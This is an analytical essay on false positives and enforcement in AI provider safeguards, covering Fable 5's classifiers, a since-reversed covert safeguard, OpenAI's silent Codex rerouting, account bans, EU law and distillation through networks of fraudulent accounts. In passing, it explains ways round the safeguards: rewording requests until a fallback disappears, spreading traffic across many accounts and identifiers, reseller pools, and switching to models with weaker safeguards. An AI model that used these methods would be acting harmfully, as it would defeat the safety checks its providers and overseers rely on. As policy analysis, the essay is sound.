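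Wrongly flagged users can also be charged for the mistake. By September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before the model had produced anything, and charged separately for the fallback model's answer. It said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these classifiers had its lowest false-positive rates. The charge may well deter attackers who try thousands of variations, but a toxicologist whose honest question is blocked pays it too. Anthropic did not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

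### The hidden safeguard

One of Fable 5's original safeguards gave users no notice when it took effect. It applied to requests for help with developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the original system card as saying that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity as it worked, or making small changes to the model itself.

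Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it was concerned about speeding up developers who might release equally powerful systems without adequate safeguards. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the share smaller.

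Anthropic justified the secrecy by saying it allowed a narrower safeguard. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in a second post, the company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Someone who sees a fallback notice can reword the request until the notice disappears. The classifier then has to catch the rewordings too, so it needs a wide margin, which produces more false positives. A hidden safeguard gives no such signal, and Anthropic said it could therefore ship one quickly "with very few false positives".

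The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and critics objected within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects many of their comments. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics worried about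 academic research.

Most of this anger was not about the visible safeguards. In the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert calls the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating and quite sensitive, but accepts that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and consistent in doing so.

The critics were right to object to the secrecy. A researcher who gets a visible fallback can use another model, rephrase the question or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days on an experiment that was never going to work. The company also loses the complaints it could use to find its mistakes, so no outsider could have checked its estimate of "very few false positives". And once the system card had revealed the safeguard, a determined rival could have looked for it by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's.

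Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company cited its terms of service and national security, including the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their own chips. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

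Anthropic warned at the time that users might see more false positives. If they did, the problem doesn't seem to have lasted, since by September the company counted this classifier among its most accurate. It gave no false-positive rate, so the size of the trade-off between secrecy and precision is unknown.

### June: retraining after one report

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic responded with a global adaptation, working with the US government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. On 30 June, it announced that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

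Blocking the accounts used to find the technique would not have stopped it, because it would have worked just as well from any other account. The new classifier blocked the technique for every user at once, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The company gave no figure for the increase, but even a small increase would be noticeable. If the new classifier wrongly flagged one more request in every thousand, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would get an extra fallback about once a week. Someone running several automated coding agents could get one every day.

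It is not obvious that the change's safety benefit alone justified making the service slightly worse for a very large number of programmers. Anthropic's own tests had found that the reported technique gave access to no capability unique to its strongest models, and that several weaker models could do the same things. On that account, the safety margin had worked as intended. This single finding came from people with no harmful purpose, but the report of it had led to a US export-control order that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, so Anthropic had strong reasons to fix the problem however small the direct danger was.

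### August: rewriting the biology classifier

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the next large adaptation, which instead made the classifier catch less. The classifier learns from a *constitution*, a written set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%.

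The update was meant to stop fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and on much clinical work. In the invented example, a nurse would go from ten fallbacks a week to one or two, while a security engineer would still have 16. The average fallback rate across all users would fall only from 3.6% to 2.3% of sessions, which greatly understates the nurse's improvement.

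Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back because Anthropic considered these fields *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. The company gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today would send requests that look much like a poisoner's, and a classifier that ignores who is asking would have little basis for telling them apart.

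If the new version still catches nearly all the harmful and dual-use requests that the old one caught, the drop means that roughly 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were on questions Anthropic now considers acceptable. That is a high proportion, though the company had said openly that it was blocking almost all of biology.

But the announcement does not report how many harmful requests either version missed, only that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A company can reduce false positives by building a classifier that tells harmless and harmful requests apart more accurately, or by raising the threshold, which lets more of both through. Anthropic's description suggests that it did both, since it says that the classifier had become better at subtle distinctions and that the boundary had moved. Without miss rates for both versions, outsiders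 can't tell how much of the drop in false positives came from letting more harmful requests through.

The 85% also covers all of Anthropic's products together, so it would not show if results were very different for, say, a chat app used for health questions and a coding tool. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had the old classifier for longer, because Anthropic updated its own apps and developer platform first.

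Anthropic has published a detection rate for a different safeguard, a monitor that asks Claude after each response whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two automated systems, so they leave out anything that both missed. They also don't show how well the blocking classifiers work, because the monitor runs only after the model has replied. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so a low number of flags doesn't necessarily mean there is little misuse.

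### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The new model was better at cyberattacks, so the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, no doubt partly because the classifiers had improved. General users could also ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

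Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The first figure almost certainly refers to the August improvement rather than a further one, since Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The article also mentions a commercial cost of false positives. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

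Fable 5's classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5's two-stage check for cybersecurity risks. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model examines only the requests the probe flags. This makes it practical to check all traffic while examining doubtful cases more carefully.

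Better classifiers have helped the nurse much more than the security engineer. On its help page, Anthropic still tells people to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. Reading requests more accurately may not be enough for these users, because an honest professional and an attacker can send the same request. Anthropic's main remedy is to exempt people whose work it has verified, which means giving up the uniform policy for them.

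## Blocking a user, an account or a whole organisation at OpenAI and Anthropic

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a harmless question, the user normally gets a weaker answer and can keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic also suspend accounts and whole organisations, and a mistaken suspension can stop someone's work for hours or days.

### OpenAI's warnings and suspensions

Many of OpenAI's customers are developers who build apps on its models through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI calls such a developer an organisation. An app may have thousands of users, but OpenAI's customer is the organisation that built it.

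OpenAI added checks for these customers when it released its GPT-5 model. A classifier sorts each request by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. The wording in November 2026 still named GPT-5, but the sample code beside it used a newer model, so the procedure presumably covers newer models too.

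OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a different sequence for hacking. Once an organisation's suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend that organisation's access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The suspension itself seems to last seven days, rather than follow seven days' notice, because OpenAI tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support.

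OpenAI asks developers to attach a *safety identifier*, a string that stays the same for each end user, to every request so that it can avoid suspending a whole app because of one person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing a username or email address to create the identifier, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without receiving the name or address.

Suppose a homework app has 2,000 users, and one of them keeps asking how to break into a school's network. OpenAI can suspend that user for a week if the developer sends user identifiers. Without them, OpenAI may suspend the whole app, and 1,999 innocent users would also lose access for a week. Sending identifiers is optional, so those users' protection depends on the developer's choice. The cybersecurity rules also mention human review and warnings only for the suspension of a single identified user. OpenAI may well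 warn organisations too, but it doesn't commit to this in the rules.

Identifiers only work if the developer is honest. OpenAI can't easily tell whether two identifiers belong to two people, so a developer could hide misuse by attaching a new one to every request, a Sybil attack inside a single account. Honest developers can have a milder version of this problem, because OpenAI lets them send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, and a blocked visitor may be able to start a new session. This is probably why OpenAI can still cut off an organisation after repeated violations, even if the organisation sends identifiers.

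Some customers have an agreement called *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers. OpenAI may suspend these organisations or their users in the same way, but it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes after the answer has begun to appear. It probably does this because it can't look back for patterns in traffic it has not stored. Customers who chose more privacy therefore face an extra source of false positives. They may also find it harder to contest a mistake unless they keep their own records, since OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who complain for the time of the request, its ID if available and a description of the task.

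The most severe penalty for an individual is in OpenAI's rules for GPT-5. OpenAI may first hold back a suspicious user's answer while it runs more checks, so an innocent person has only a short wait. But if it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier completely, and it says it cannot currently reverse the block. These restrictions currently apply to suspicious requests about biology and chemistry. A student whom OpenAI wrongly blocks for asking about toxicology would therefore be worse off than a suspected hacker whose suspension ends after a week.

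The developer could give the student a new identifier. But OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so doing this would go against the rules and risk the whole app's access. The student may not know that OpenAI made the decision, because OpenAI sends its notices to the developer, who has to investigate them and decide what to tell the user.

### Codex users moved to an older model

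OpenAI uses a milder penalty in Codex, its tool for writing software. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this as the first model that OpenAI rated as highly capable of cyberattacks. If a classifier flagged a request as suspicious, OpenAI sent it to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI could do this with every request from the account, including those unrelated to security. This was a fallback like Fable 5's, except that OpenAI could apply it to a user as well as to a single request.

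Within days, paying users noticed that Codex had become slower and worse. In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user describes switching on detailed logs on 12 February and finding that GPT-5.2 had produced the answers. Another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be OpenAI's response: users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity, and the company planned to add notices to Codex so that people would know about the switch.

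By promising notices, OpenAI in effect admitted that it had moved people to another model without properly telling them. Some of the mistaken flags reportedly came from a bug that OpenAI soon fixed, and those users got the model back without having to do anything. It is unclear how many people the switch affected. Verification did not always solve the problem, since the user who checked the logs was switched again after verifying.

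The false positives continued after February. Vaughan counts dozens of reports on Codex's public issue tracker, including one in April from a user who was only tidying up an app's interface. Code for logins and cookies, which almost every web developer has to write, was a common trigger. By then Codex showed a banner about multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk. Affected users could apply for verified access or wait for the restriction to end. In June, OpenAI said marking a response as wrongly blocked would not immediately remove checks on an account.

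Vaughan advises developers to say in their instructions that the work is defensive and that they own the systems they are testing. This might help an honest programmer, but an attacker can write the same sentences. The advice helps only if the classifier gives these statements significant weight, which also makes it easier to fool.

Moving an account to an older model is much less harmful than closing it. The February users could keep working, though more slowly and at the same price. But the move was secret, and users who don't know they were wrongly flagged can't report the error. Fable 5's hidden safeguard had the same drawback.

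### Wrongful suspensions at OpenAI

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse". According to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the researcher had been *reverse engineering* their own Samsung television (taking apart its software to find out how it works). They had described the project online two days before the ban. The account held about $500 in credit.

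Three days later, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that such blocks were mostly accidental, that the boundary was hard to draw and that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering. OpenAI restored the account on 3 November and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding tool also restricted some reverse engineering.

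OpenAI took 11 days to restore this account, even though the researcher was well known and OpenAI staff were discussing the problem in public after three days. It corrected a large batch of mistakes in June much faster. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, shows that the company wrongly suspended an unstated number of accounts on 5 June and restored most of them within about three hours. It found more affected users that evening and finished dealing with their subscriptions and credits the next morning. A mistake that affects many people at once is easy to notice, as with Gmail's faulty filter in 2009.

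The June suspensions also led to a dispute over appeals. In the forum post *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing at once and being rejected, while people who had waited got their accounts back automatically. OpenAI's support staff said they could not override or review a final decision. A staff member then replied that this ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. If that is right, the ban may have been correct. But a rule against reopening any final decision would also keep someone wrongly banned if their appeal failed before the company discovered its own mistake.

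A successful appeal doesn't always help either. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a user says OpenAI admitted closing their account in error and promised to restore access, but never did. Only the user's side of this case is public.

In early November, many people complained of another wave of account closures. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese article, lists the types of account reportedly closed: shared accounts, student accounts, and accounts from countries where subscriptions are cheap, such as Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt. OpenAI had not commented by 8 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) treats the reports as unverified. If OpenAI was looking for resellers who buy subscriptions where they are cheapest, ordinary customers in Turkey or Egypt could easily look suspicious just because of where they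 live. That would be a disparate impact, but these reports are too weak to show that it happened.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year, which gives a broader picture than individual complaints. The table combines the figures Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

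| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 14 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 14 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 12 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 37 |

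In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Appeals grew at about the same rate, but the number of overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. The bans may have become less accurate, Anthropic may have become better at recognising its mistakes, or it may have reversed one large batch of bad bans. The totals are consistent with all three explanations, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

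The last column is not an error rate, because it leaves out wrongly banned users who never appealed or whose appeals failed. If a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s is the share of those appeals that succeed, then

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a × s)

provided that Anthropic overturned only bans that really were wrong. Neither a nor s is public. The values below are guesses, applied to the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026.

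| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 14.7% |

All three rows are consistent with the published totals, so the true number of wrongful bans could be anywhere in this range or outside it. Many people with a free account probably wouldn't appeal, because opening another account or switching to a competitor is easier. Someone who pays for the service and has months of work stored there has much more reason to appeal.

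Automated accounts distort the rate in another way. People who use software to register accounts in bulk usually replace a banned account instead of appealing. Anthropic's totals don't separate these accounts from those of real customers. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans hit automated accounts, and every overturned ban belonged to a real customer, then Anthropic overturned 3% of its bans on real customers, eight times the rate in the table. Banning more automated accounts could lower the overall rate even if the company became more careless with real customers.

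The totals also combine bans for different offences. According to Anthropic, grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, and creating an account in a country where it does not offer Claude. Its 2025 reports mentioned only the usage policy, so some of the growth may come from counting more kinds of ban.

A ban based on where a person is does not depend on what they asked Claude to do. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

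To appeal, a banned user has to log in to the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Users can also export their data, which makes a wrongful ban less damaging, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

### When a whole company loses access

The best-documented case of Anthropic wrongly blocking a company involves Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the only explanation was an email about a breach of the usage policy, with no details, and that the firm could appeal only through an online form. Employees lost their past conversations and the connections they had set up between Claude and other software.

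Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained on X, and Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that the suspension was a false positive. Nobody has published what triggered it. Tom's Hardware could not establish whether the publicity sped up the review. Other users replied to Molina that they had been waiting months for an answer to the same form.

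A similar report from the same month is harder to check, because its author is anonymous and Anthropic has not confirmed it. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, describes about 70 colleagues waking up to suspension emails. Each email included a link for the recipient to appeal, so the employee at first assumed the ban was personal and tried to remember what might have caused it. Even the company's administrators had received no warning.

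If one employee's activity can suspend a whole company, everyone there bears the risk of everyone else's false positives. In the worked example near the start, an innocent account had a 0.34% chance of a wrongful block in any week. If a service blocked a 60-person company whenever one employee's account reached the threshold, the company's weekly chance of a block would be

1 − (1 − 0.0034)^60 ≈ 18%

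Each employee would be more than 50 times as likely to lose access as someone with an individual account. These numbers are invented and far too high for a real service, which would block most of its corporate customers within a few months at such rates. But the risk multiplies in the same way at low rates. If an individual had a one in a million chance of being wrongly blocked each week, a company of 60 would have a chance of about 60 in a million.

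Blocking the organisation makes sense if the people who run it are responsible, or if they can quickly replace a banned employee's account. It makes much less sense as a first response to one suspicious user at an established firm. The provider already knows which employee sent each request to Claude, so it could suspend that person and ask an administrator to investigate. MIT's libraries handled excessive downloading in much the same way, and a warning was nearly always enough.

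Anthropic now distinguishes between an organisation and its members in at least some cases. If it puts an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing see which organisation is affected and can request a review. This would have spared the agricultural company's employees some worry, but it would not have let them keep working. For API customers, Anthropic still bases its warnings on violations across the entire API account. A large app with a low rate of misuse could therefore reach a fixed threshold sooner than a small app with a high rate, unless Anthropic adjusts for size.

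The word "organisation" can also refer to one person. In the blog post *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, hugodaniel describes paying €220 a month for an individual subscription and receiving the error "This organization has been disabled." Anthropic did not tell him what he had done wrong, so the reason in the title is his guess.

### Rights to reasons and review in the European Union

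European law gives some users a right to an explanation and a review, but it was written mostly for other services. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, bases a service's duties on what it does with its users' content.

Article 17 applies to *hosting services*, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must tell the user what facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule the user broke and how, and how to challenge the decision. This explanation has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". An email like the one Belo received would almost certainly fall short.

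Article 20 adds a right to complain, but it applies only to *online platforms*, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. Platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform cannot leave them entirely to software. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent certified body, although its decisions are not binding. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

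A social network clearly has to follow all of these rules, but an AI service may have to follow only some of them. Article 20 is a poor fit for private conversations with a chatbot, which do not spread anything to the public. It is a better fit for services where users can publish conversations or share chatbots they have customised. A chatbot that saves conversations might count as a hosting service under Article 17, but the company could reply that storage is only a minor part of generating answers. The case for calling an API a hosting service is weaker, especially when the customer has zero data retention.

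Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the DSA covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others, and its overview does not list which. A banned user therefore can't easily tell whether Anthropic thinks it owes them a full explanation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may be more useful, because it applies to personal data whatever kind of service uses it. Article 22 restricts decisions a company makes about a person solely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A company can still make such decisions when a contract requires them, for example, but the person must then be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

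Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the score.

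OpenAI's safety identifiers could create a similar division of responsibility. Suppose OpenAI's classifier flags an identifier, OpenAI warns the developer, and the developer closes the user's account without investigating. The developer made the final decision but relied entirely on OpenAI's flag, so the flag might count as the automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. The same question would arise if a company's own reviewers approved nearly every ban that its classifier proposed, because reviewers who rarely disagree add little protection.

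Losing an AI account may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied it to Uber's deactivation of the accounts of drivers, who lost their income as a result, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude or Codex might have a comparable claim, but someone who uses a free account for recipes probably would not. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a firm in Belo's position could not invoke Article 22 for itself even if it were in Europe.

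### Whether detailed reasons help abusers

A provider can object that detailed reasons would help abusers avoid detection. If it identified the exact request behind a ban, an attacker would know what to change before opening the next account. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026 for hiding its safeguard on AI development, saying that people can keep probing a safeguard they can see.

The objection has some force, but a vague notice often hides less than it seems to. If an attacker sends a different version of a request from each of 20 accounts, the accounts that aren't blocked show which versions work, whatever the notices say. A vague notice is more useful against someone who has sent hundreds of different requests from one account, because they can't tell which request caused it. An honest customer who has received a warning usually can't tell either, for the same reason.

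In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes receiving such a warning about Codex. The warning did not identify the request, the relevant part of the policy or what to avoid in future. The developer was building ordinary business software with logins, backups and data exports, and did not know how to continue without risking the account. OpenAI lets users appeal a warning, but it is hard to contest one without knowing what it refers to.

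Naming the type of violation and the approximate date would help an innocent person a lot and give away very little, since an attacker already knows what they were trying to do. OpenAI's "Cyber Abuse" label was brief, but it let the television's owner guess what had gone wrong. If more detail would expose a safeguard, the provider could show that detail to an independent reviewer instead of the user. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how an automated decision used their data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

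## Networks of false accounts: the distillation campaigns against Claude

A ban protects a service only if the banned user stays away. Someone who loses one account may give up, but a company that wants millions of answers can open thousands of accounts and keep going when some are banned. Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude.

Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic doesn't let competitors distil Claude, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes distillation campaigns that produced more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to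 MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies got access through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to people who can't buy it directly. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

The campaigns grew during the year. Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google found more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to the security news site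 The Hacker News, and OpenAI has accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### Replies from China

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. But China's commerce ministry said in a statement, translated by the research centre CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the accusations had no evidence behind them and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

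In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their model development. An Bo, an AI professor in Singapore, told the Global Times that this did not match the public evidence, which showed a good deal of original work on efficiency (冯, 2026, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*). China's commerce ministry again rejected the charge and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

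Outsiders can't determine how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and its attributions rest largely on records that only it can see. There is stronger evidence that the account networks exist, because Uren summarises a separate profile of the resale market, written by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that describes the same trade from the sellers' side.

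### Why single-account rules miss them

Spread over enough accounts, even a huge campaign leaves little on each one. The last column of the table is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
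| Alibaba at its later peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 860 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout. If some lasted only part of the period, the average active account sent more requests per day than these figures show. Even so, only Alibaba's peak looks high for one customer, since a programmer with a coding agent can easily send a few hundred requests a day. If Anthropic had limited every new account to 20 requests a day, Alibaba's 25,000 accounts could still have completed the spring campaign in 58 days instead of 45.

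The content of the requests may not help identify distillation either. In Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Thousands of honest customers probably write something similar. In the Moonshot campaign in the table, the requests came from ordinary people. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as the work of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

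Banned accounts are also easy to replace. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In a separate case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

If an account costs c to open and lasts for n exchanges, replacing accounts adds c/n to the cost of each exchange. Alibaba's spring campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account. At a hypothetical price of $10 per account, replacement would have added less than one cent per exchange. Banning accounts twice as fast would double that amount, which might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly matter to Alibaba.

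Using many accounts doesn't help evade a uniform safeguard. When Zhipu, another of the seven companies, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, the same classifiers applied to every account, and it eventually gave up. But its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Linking accounts into groups

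A provider can also look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In its simplest form, the method links any two accounts that share a suspicious trait, and treats all accounts connected by a chain of links as one group. The provider then applies its threshold to the group. If 300 accounts each send 20 versions of the same prompt a day, the group's total of 6,000 stands out even though no single account does. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together, rather than ban them one by one. This gives the organisation less time to move its traffic, but the accounts presumably keep working while Anthropic investigates.

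According to Anthropic, one pool of Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies. Honest people use these too. Residential proxies route traffic through ordinary homes, like the peer-to-peer proxies that Wikipedia blocked. If a service groups accounts by a simple chain of links, an honest customer could be included just for sharing an IP address with one of these proxies.

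Banning only accounts that have several suspicious traits reduces the number of honest users banned, but by less than it seems, because people who care about privacy tend to take several precautions. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts, of which 2% use a proxy or VPN, 5% a virtual card and 5% a disposable email address, and a network of 1,000 false accounts that all use all three. If the traits were independent among honest users, only about 50 honest accounts would have all three, and about 95% of the banned accounts would be false. But if a fifth of the honest proxy and VPN users also had the other two traits, the ban would hit 4,000 honest accounts, four times the number of false ones.

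Similar behaviour is usually better evidence than similar sign-up details, though it can also mislead. When a lecturer sets 300 students an assignment that uses Claude, the provider may see 300 new accounts on one campus network sending nearly the same prompt in the same week. The students would stop after a few prompts each, while a distillation campaign sends tens of thousands of variations of a prompt targeting one narrow skill. A provider can therefore tell them apart if it waits long enough, but it may not be able to on the first day.

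Anthropic has not published how many honest accounts it banned in these investigations. Its systems can request proof of identity before banning an account for signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. This gives some suspected users a chance to clear themselves, which helps honest people who have suitable documents and are willing to share them.

### Customers of the resellers

A reseller can make many people look like one user, the reverse of a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. Anthropic describes an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days and turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Banning such an account cuts off every customer, whatever each was doing.

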